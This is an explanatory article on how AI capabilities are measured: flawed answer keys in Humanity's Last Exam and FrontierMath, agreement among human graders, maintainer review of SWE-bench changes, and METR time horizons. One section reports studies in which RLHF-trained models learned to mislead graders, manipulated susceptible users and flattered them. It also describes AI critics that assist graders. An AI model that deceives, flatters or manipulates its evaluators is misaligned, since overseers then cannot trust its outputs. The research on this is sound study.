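When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored about 3% and no model reached 10%. About a year later, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the questions without images. The exam has no expert baseline like GPQA's because it covers so many subjects that any one specialist could answer only a small part of it.

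Epoch AI built FrontierMath with professional mathematicians, who wrote and vetted several hundred original problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI has published only twelve problems, to keep the rest out of training data. OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. A companion set of unsolved problems has no answer key.

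The model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A program compares that answer with the key, and nobody reads the reasoning. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes a warning from the problems' makers that a right answer doesn't prove right reasoning. For one problem, a few simple simulations were enough to make a good guess.

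FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to nearly 90% in about nineteen months. In November 2024, the best of six models solved 2% of the problems. That December, OpenAI announced a score of more than 25% for o3, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model, and the problem set changed between the two tests. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

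The human baseline for FrontierMath comes from a competition that Epoch AI held on a small subset of the problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the subset and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. The teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. Whether o4-mini outperformed human mathematicians in 2025 therefore depends on whether the baseline is the average team or all the teams combined. Epoch AI warns that the subset was not representative, which makes either figure a poor threshold for the full set.

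### What the auditors found

In July 2025 the research company FutureHouse published a review of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of its own AI agents for searching scientific literature, together with independent experts, to compare each answer with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) summarises the results: peer-reviewed papers directly contradict about 30% of the answers (FutureHouse's own figure is 29%) and support about half, while the remaining 20% or so depend on interpretation. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The key gives oganesson, but physicists have made only about five atoms of it. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave as a noble gas at all. According to The Decoder's *Nearly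 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse released a smaller set of the questions that passed its review.

Phan and colleagues replied in a revision of their paper, reporting their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of them. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. For the exam as a whole they estimate 15.4%. They add that physicians often disagree about complex questions and that other difficult benchmarks have similar rates.

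Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from the counting rule. Neither figure is strictly an error rate, because an expert who disagrees with a key may be wrong, and experts who agree with it may share its mistake. Even 18% is high for a test whose questions are supposed to have one objectively correct answer.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and worked solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts chose between the corrections or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain unresolved.

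Some of the 1,143 questions had a flaw only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so 1,143 out of 2,500 is not the share of wrong keys. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole exam after the revision and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If all the gain came from those questions, they make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table. This share includes questions with a correct key but faulty wording, so the share of wrong keys is lower, though the unresolved questions could raise it.

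One corrected computer science question concerns a method for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because in practice graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because the algorithm, ignoring rounding, accepts every proposal when the two probabilities are equal.

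The largest correction was to FrontierMath. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a second version, with 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) corrected or removed. It had corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. Early human reviews had flagged only about one problem in 20, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Much of the difference is probably because reviewers have to solve a problem to be sure its answer is right, which takes hours or days.

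GPQA seems to have fewer errors. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions in GPQA Diamond may be invalid. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* reports that an independent audit of GPQA and two other sets found up to 12% of questions broken, and that the best models scored around 98% after cleaning.

| Questions | Reviewer | Result |
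|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198) | Epoch AI | About 8% may be invalid |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only chemistry and biology (321) | FutureHouse | 29% contradicted by published research |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | Phan and colleagues | 18% disputed, or 25% if one dissent is enough |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all (2,500) | Zhai and colleagues | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |
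| FrontierMath, all tiers (350) | Epoch AI | 42% corrected or removed |

### The ceiling set by wrong keys

Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong. A model answers a fraction a of the soundly keyed questions correctly, and on the others it happens to give the wrong answer in the key a fraction m of the time. Its score is:

score = a(1 − e) + m·e

A perfect model has a = 1 and, if each question has only one right answer, m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 15% of the keys are wrong, which is close to Phan and colleagues' estimate of disagreement for Humanity's Last Exam, it scores 85%. A developer with a capability threshold of 90% would conclude that the perfect model falls short. To reach 90%, a model with no errors on the sound questions would have to match a third of the wrong keys.

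Scores on GPQA Diamond may already include some credit for matching wrong keys. If 8% of its questions have wrong keys, that is about 16 questions. Gemini 4 scored 96.4%, which means it missed only about 7 questions, so it must have given the keyed answer on at least 9 of the 16. Contamination could explain this, since Qin and colleagues found one base model reciting GPQA questions. But an ambiguous question may also count as invalid even though its key is one of two defensible answers, and a model whose own answer is not among the four options may pick the keyed one by elimination or luck. The 8% estimate may also be too high. Under any of these explanations, a rise from 94% to 96% on this set is weak evidence that models have become better at science.

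The ceiling was far lower on the original FrontierMath. If every error Epoch AI dealt with had made the answer key wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58%. If only the third of problems that the review first flagged as having fatal errors had wrong answers in the key, it would have scored about 67%. A 70% threshold was therefore probably out of reach even for a perfect model.

Wrong keys also lower scores that are well below the ceiling, so models appear to cross thresholds later than they should. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on Humanity's Last Exam with the original questions and 48.2% with the revised ones, so it would pass a 45% threshold only with the revised set. Wrong keys affect rankings less. The seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results rank in the same order before and after the revision, except for a tie that it broke, and Digital Applied reports that FrontierMath's rankings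 also stayed broadly the same. Someone who only wants to know which model is best can tolerate many wrong keys, as long as they lower every model's score by about the same amount.

But corrected answer keys cannot account for the recent jump in scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% in early 2026, which is at most 4 of the original 50 problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have had 16 of the 43 in the new version, or 37%, compared with 88% for Fable 5.

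### When a model disagrees with the key

A disagreement with the key is better evidence against the key when the model is strong. Take a test with 10% wrong keys and assume that a model never matches one of them. The model then disagrees with the key on all the badly keyed questions and on the sound questions it gets wrong. Among all its disagreements, the share in which the key is at fault is:

e ÷ [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

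If a model answers 40% of the sound questions correctly, 16% of its disagreements with the answer key come from flawed questions, so a reviewer who checked the disagreements would mostly find the model's mistakes. That share rises to 53% for a model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly. At 99% it is 92%, so the disagreements mainly identify questions that need repair.

When several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, that is stronger evidence of an error than one model's answer. But the models are rarely independent, because they learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same misconception. Reviewers therefore do better to treat disagreement with the key as a reason to check the question than as proof that the key is wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, automated the search by looking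 for questions on which the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models does not fit the rest of the test. For example, a question is suspect if strong models miss it while weak models get it right. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions they flagged were defective. Some had a correct key but a faulty marking program. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a program that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00".

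The same formula explains why Humanity's Last Exam has so many disputed keys. Its organisers kept the questions on which models disagreed with the writer's answer, which included questions the writer had answered wrongly. Roughly 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed this filter. If 18% of the questions that passed had wrong keys, they made up about 3.3% of all attempts. A contributor error rate of one in thirty could therefore have produced an exam with nearly one wrong key in five. This calculation treats every attempt as a new question, although contributors often reworded old ones, and assumes that reviewers removed sound and defective questions at the same rate. It still shows how strongly the filter concentrates errors. The effect grows as models improve, because they answer more of the sound questions correctly and so fewer of those pass the filter.

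Zhai and colleagues' scores also suggest that many of the flawed questions got into the exam because of their errors and were otherwise fairly easy. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's score on those questions rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, well above its 43.3% on the whole revised exam. All seven models did better on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole, though for Gemini 3 Pro the difference was less than a point.

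The revision is partly circular because models supplied some of the evidence for the new keys, and one of the seven, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, is Alibaba's own. If the experts leaned towards an answer because the models kept giving it, the revision would raise scores even where the old key was right. The two repair teams and the final human decision reduce this risk but can't remove it on questions where the experts were unsure.

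GPQA kept questions that outsiders missed, which let in wrong keys, much as the model filter did for Humanity's Last Exam. For Diamond, it also required experts to arrive at the keyed answer independently, which removes most wrong keys. This check works only while enough experts can solve the questions. On FrontierMath, a second solution can take a specialist days. In the parts of Humanity's Last Exam that failed Zhai and colleagues' initial check, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities remain uncertain, while in mathematics 37% are definitely wrong. The rate of proven error is lower in the humanities mostly because errors there are hard to prove.

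In a May 2026 newsletter listed in its *AI in math*, Epoch AI declared the classic reasoning benchmark dead. It argued that a new test has to give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who outperform the models. A test maker who gives up easy grading can ask for essays, designs or full proofs, but someone must then judge them without an answer key.

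## Human graders as the reference standard

Essays, designs and full proofs rarely match a reference answer word for word, so tests that use them depend on people to judge the work. This worked well while graders knew more than candidates. Graders respond to how an answer is written and may judge one model accurately and another badly, whereas a wrong answer key is wrong in the same way for every model.

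### How people grade and how far they agree

A rubric lists criteria and the points each is worth, such as two points for naming the right precedent. Rubrics make marks more consistent, but an answer earns no points for strengths the rubric's writer did not foresee. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two pieces of work on the same task, often one by a person and one by a model, and picks the better one. This gives a win rate, which needs no pass mark because a model that wins half the time is level with the people it is compared with.

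In blind marking, graders don't know who or what produced the work. This is harder to arrange for models than for students, because graders may recognise a model's prose. Law professors at the University of Maryland planned to disguise a model's answers by telling it to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes, as hurried students do, and having their registrar paste the answers into the usual exam software.

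Raw grader agreement can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everyone will agree most of the time even if they never read the papers. Statisticians therefore correct for chance. The usual measure for two graders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders agree on 80% of essays. If each passes half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each passes 80%, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa falls to about 0.38.

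In 2014, the organisers of the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 human-written papers to two separate committees of experts in the field. The committees made the same decision on about 74% of them. But each committee was accepting fewer than a quarter of papers, so they would have agreed on about 65% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.26.

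### Law finals and the Mathematical Olympiad

A law professor reads every final exam in a course and grades them on a curve, which ranks the students against each other. In spring 2025, seven Maryland professors gave their finals to OpenAI's o3 and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), o3 received three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, answers from GPT-4 Turbo would have earned between B+ and D.

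The professors explain two of o3's lowest grades. In Administrative Law, where it got the B, o3 had not seen the recent case that overruled *Chevron*, a central precedent. In Secured Transactions, the professors forgot to give it a key part of the instructions. Only the second is purely a fault of the test, because not knowing that a leading case has been overruled is a real problem for a lawyer, even if a search tool would fix it. Blind marking was planned for the following round, so in 2025 the graders could probably tell which answers came from the model.

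The professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists the grades as two A+s, "three As, two As" and a B+, so one of the two "A" entries is probably missing a minus sign. The professors call the results good but "far short of superhuman", and not noticeably better than o3's. They suggest the results may fit a plateau on other legal benchmarks, but say they could also be noise in a small sample.

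The case for a plateau depends on how the grades are counted. On a common scale where an A+ is 4.33 and each step down subtracts a third of a point, o3 averaged 3.79 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.88 or 3.92, depending on where the minus sign belongs. GPT-5.5 therefore averaged slightly higher despite getting fewer A+s. Excusing o3's two explained grades raises its average to 4.00 and puts it slightly ahead. With eight grades each, chance could move the difference by roughly 0.4 either way, which is more than the step from A− to A. The results are consistent with a plateau, a modest improvement or a small decline.

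A student curve also has a ceiling at A+, but GPT-5.5 scored below that on most of its papers, so it had not yet reached the limit. It may have lost some marks by missing what professors look for, such as the cases they covered in class. In a single trial in 2025, however, o3 did slightly worse when given one professor's full 70,000 words of class notes.

Mathematical proofs are easier to grade consistently. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the school pupils competing. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that judges had refined this practice over decades, and that it worked so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was for an AI test. The judges gave Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI announced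 the same score for an experimental model, but three former medallists, not the official judges, had marked its solutions.

Both models earned full marks on five problems and no marks on the sixth. One point fewer would have meant silver instead of gold, so the claim that AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 depends on very precise marking. The official judges could mark that precisely because they knew correct solutions to all six problems and had marked hundreds of attempts at each. They would not have that advantage on a problem that nobody had solved.

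Epoch AI recommends making more use of settings where people already judge each other's work. It suggests testing whether a model can win a best-paper award, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. Such tests already have a human baseline and judges who care about the outcome, but those judges can be inconsistent. If two committees disagree about a quarter of papers, one acceptance is weak evidence of the author's ability. A model would need to submit many papers, and editors may object.

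### Professionals and physicians as graders

OpenAI's GDPval applies pairwise comparison to office and professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks from their own jobs. The full set has 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and 220 of them are public. A professional and a model each complete the task, and other professionals in the same occupation compare the two results without knowing which one the model produced.

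In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. Graders tended to favour Claude for layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, so the ranking partly reflects how much each grader cared about appearance. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These scores count ties as successes for the model, so a model that scores 50% loses half its comparisons and wins fewer than half, which puts it slightly behind the professionals. The jump from 47.6% to 70.9% is large enough that most reasonable ways of counting ties would probably show models catching up with the professionals in late 2025 or early 2026. But that threshold applies to self-contained tasks with written instructions. In most jobs, people also have to find out what the client wants, and they can revise their work.

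HealthBench, also from OpenAI, grades answers with rubrics. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. An answer can gain up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, such as telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose up to 10 for something harmful. An AI judge determines which criteria an answer meets. To check the judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on a smaller group of criteria that several physicians had agreed were important.

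Even on those criteria, physicians agreed with each other only about 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the topic. If "met" and "not met" were equally common, those rates would correspond to a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.5. The graders only had to judge whether an answer did one particular thing, which is much easier than judging whether it was good medical advice. Some of the disagreement surely comes from vague wording and some from real differences in medical opinion. Better rubrics could reduce only the disagreement caused by vague wording.

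HealthBench also tested whether physicians could improve models' answers. They improved answers from models of September 2024 but, on average, not those from models of April 2025. By this measure, models crossed a threshold between those dates, after which physicians' editing no longer helped. The rubrics reward thorough answers, which may have favoured the models because busy physicians write briefly.

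### What grader error does to a win rate

Suppose a model's work is truly better than a professional's on a share w of tasks, and graders pick the better piece with probability g. The model is credited with a win when its work is better and the grader sees that, or when its work is worse and the grader gets it wrong:

observed win rate = gw + (1 − g)(1 − w)

If the model truly wins 90% of the time and g is 0.7, the observed rate is 0.63 + 0.03 = 66%.

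| True win rate | g = 0.5 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.7 | g = 0.8 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 54% | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| 90% | 50% | 58% | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| 100% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Random grading errors pull observed win rates towards 50%, but they don't shift a true win rate of 50%. A threshold of parity with professionals is therefore fairly safe, provided graders are better than chance and don't favour either side. This isn't true of higher thresholds, because the observed win rate can't exceed g, the probability that a grader picks the better answer. Graders who are right 70% of the time could not certify that a model beats professionals on 80% of tasks, even if it beat them on every one. If g falls to 0.5, the observed win rate is 50% however much better the model is.

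A grader's accuracy, g, can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated from how often graders agree. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability g² + (1 − g)² if their mistakes are independent. GDPval's professional graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time, which implies that g is about 0.82, ignoring ties. With that accuracy, a true win rate of 90% would be measured as 76%. The real g may be lower, because graders who share a bias, such as a preference for attractive formatting, agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

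With a value for g, one can work backwards to the true win rate:

w = (observed win rate − (1 − g)) ÷ (2g − 1)

As graders get worse, the divisor shrinks, which magnifies any other error in the measurement. At g = 0.9, a sampling error of 3 points in the observed rate becomes an error of about 4 points in the corrected rate. At g = 0.55, it becomes an error of 30 points, which makes the correction useless.

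The formula treats g as fixed, but g probably changes with the model. Graders easily spot a missing section or an arithmetic mistake, but once models stop making such errors, graders may not see the remaining differences in quality. For example, a model that truly wins 70% of comparisons would score 62% with graders whose g is 0.8. A successor that truly wins 90%, but in subtler ways that lower g to 0.65, would also score 62%. Human grades can therefore stay flat while models improve, although there is no sign of this in Maryland's eight law papers.

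Graders can also do worse than chance, like the radiologists who would mark a correct early diagnosis as a false alarm. If g is 0.4, a model that is better than a person 90% of the time appears to win 42% of the time, so testers would conclude that it is slightly worse.

### Code that passes its tests

Software offers a way to compare human graders with automatic ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a program marks each proposed change to the code by running tests on it. In a working project, a maintainer also has to read the change and agree to merge it into the main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often maintainers would do so. ("PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes.)

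METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes that five models had written. Nearly all of these changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and they were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

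After that adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' score was 24 percentage points below the automatic one, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Suppose they wrongly accept 10% of bad changes and rightly accept 68% of good ones. A raw rate of 34% then implies that (34 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10), or 41%, of the changes are good, not 50%. Other factors could make the true figure higher. Maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes, which would inflate the 68%, and a lower baseline would raise the models' adjusted scores. The models also had one attempt each, while a human contributor normally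 gets comments and tries again. METR says the result is not evidence of a basic limit on what models can do, and that better prompting might fix many of the complaints.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that had been the best at their release. In one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than automatic scores. For dating a threshold, the size of the gap matters more than its growth, because automatic tests would give too early a date for when models could resolve half of such problems to a maintainer's satisfaction. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap for current models may be quite different.

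### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Maintainers can at least run the code, but much of the work of AI research, such as choosing which experiment is worth doing, can't be checked that way. METR has begun to include tasks of this kind alongside the coding tasks it uses to calculate its time horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results on public models.

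In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is something like a competent proposal, which may still not be worth running. Either statement alone could mislead readers, by hiding the models' progress or by suggesting that they can already do the job.

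METR's researchers are good graders for this task in one respect, because they know which evaluations they need. But they also judge by their own taste in research, and an unfamiliar design may look useless until somebody tries it. The best check would be to run a sample of the designs, including some that the graders rejected, and see which produced informative results. That would take months, whereas grading the designs is now quick.

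In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and, according to Newsroom America, did worse than people. METR (2026) had used similar material, from a dataset of conceptual arguments rated by people, to test Opus 5.5 in September before its release. If the score measures how closely a model's ratings match people's, it treats the human ratings as correct, and the raters' mistakes will matter once models rate arguments as well as people do. Models are still clearly worse than people at this, so the present result probably reflects real weakness.

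METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. There is some evidence that the weakness extends beyond METR's examples. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, though people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

### Answers that persuade graders

Developers use human judgments to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer to an awkward right one, training may reward the language model for being convincing.

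In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model's tasks were to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count the graders' mistakes. After training, people approved more answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

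The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. On the reading questions, it selected or invented supporting evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and more of the faulty ones passed the few simple tests a hurried person would try. Blind marking does not prevent this, because the persuasion is in the answer itself. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a rise of 24 points in the share of wrong answers accepted adds 12 points to its approval rate. A model could therefore cross a threshold of, for example, 70% approval without any gain in ability.

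Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the paper's code and reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments and reran it, they did not find the effect. The original error rates are therefore a poor guide to how ordinary training affects graders.

Two other cases show that training on approval can raise approval for the wrong reasons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither case shows that experts with enough time would accept more wrong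 answers, but both make it unwise to measure a model with the same kind of judgment that trained it.

AI can also help graders. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had a model write criticisms of summaries and showed them to the people checking those summaries. With this help, people found about 50% more flaws, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead.

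McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did the same for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs and describe them as a reviewer would, and trained a version of GPT-4 to write such criticisms. On mistakes that models had made naturally, graders preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and developers had been treating those ratings as ground truth.

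The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs. The human grader only has to decide whether a report is right, which is easy when it includes evidence the grader can check, such as an input on which the program fails. Other researchers have gone further and let two models debate in front of a human judge.

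Both studies of critics could measure success because somebody knew where at least some of the flaws were. When a grader and a critic both find nothing wrong with a 50-page proof, the proof may be correct, or both may have missed the same error. Planting errors in similar proofs gives an estimate of how often the grader and critic miss one, but only for the kinds of error people think to plant.

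## Placing models on one scale by item difficulty or human working time

Software can mark many tasks, so tests built from them don't depend on what a human grader can verify. But models soon score near the maximum on these tests, and a score on the old test can't be compared with a score on its replacement. Epoch AI and METR have each built a statistical scale that covers easy and hard tasks together. Epoch AI estimates a test's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it, while METR uses the time that skilled people need for each task. The equation behind both scales comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that examination boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers.

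### One curve with two kinds of difficulty

The equation gives a model's chance of success:

chance of success = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the task. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at x = 0, where capability equals difficulty, 73% at x = 1, 88% at x = 2 and 12% at x = −2. α is the test's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models of similar capability.

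Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale by a method that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. It treats a whole benchmark as a single item and puts the model's score in place of its chance of success. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, puts the data at about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of which have taken only a minority of the benchmarks. A made-up example shows how the index copes with those gaps:

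| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 12% |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% |
| Model Z | not tested | 88% |

Let α be 1 for both tests, and set X's capability at 0. X scores 50% on the old test, so that test's difficulty is also 0. Y scores 88% on it, so Y's capability is 2. Y scores 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 2, which fits X's score of 12%. Z scores 88% on the new test, so its capability is 4. The equation predicts that Z would score 98% on the old test, which it never took. Real scores don't fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the scores.

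The zero in this example was arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving α. Lewis points out that Epoch AI first put GPT-5 at 2.7 and now puts it at 150, only because Epoch changed its convention for the scale. A capability threshold of 160 on this index would mean nothing until somebody described what models at that level can do.

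METR's scale has a unit that people already understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, replaced the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human working time:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose a model attempts each of four tasks eight times:

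| Human time | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes | 256 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 8 attempts | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The best-fitting curve crosses 50% at about 62 minutes and 80% at about 10 minutes. It crosses 99% at 8 seconds, but the shortest task takes 4 minutes, so the 99% figure is an extrapolation.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, not by how long the model runs. A model may need only five minutes to finish a task that takes a human an hour, or it may run all night and fail.

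### Horizons from 2025 to early 2026

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model only has to identify which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, which takes people 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. One of the tasks that take people eight hours is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

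Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, with about eight attempts per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, with a confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They trust this trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

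In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the previous version.

| Model | First version (95% interval) | Version 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes (3–10) | 4 minutes (2–7) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
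| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, though the models themselves had not changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to the new tasks, which probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

These horizons can help estimate when models reached a threshold, such as a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a full eight-hour working day. The estimated horizon was 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which suggests that models crossed the threshold between the two releases. But Opus 4.5's interval extends to 12.2 hours and Opus 4.6's starts at about 5, so Opus 4.5 may already have crossed the threshold, or Opus 4.6 may still have been short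 of it.

METR dates each model by its release, so testing a model late doesn't delay the date recorded for crossing a threshold. That date can still be late if METR skips a model, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that it may skip some releases.

### When a model fails almost nothing

The longer tasks in version 1.1 narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, reducing its upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wider again, at roughly 5 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough for that model to fail.

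The made-up example shows why failures matter so much. Suppose a successor to that model succeeds in all 32 attempts, and suppose that β is 0.5 for each doubling of task length. The chance of such a perfect record depends on the successor's true horizon:

| True 50% horizon | Chance of 32 successes in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 17 hours | 2% |
| 68 hours | 20% |
| 273 hours | 54% |
| 1,092 hours | 80% |

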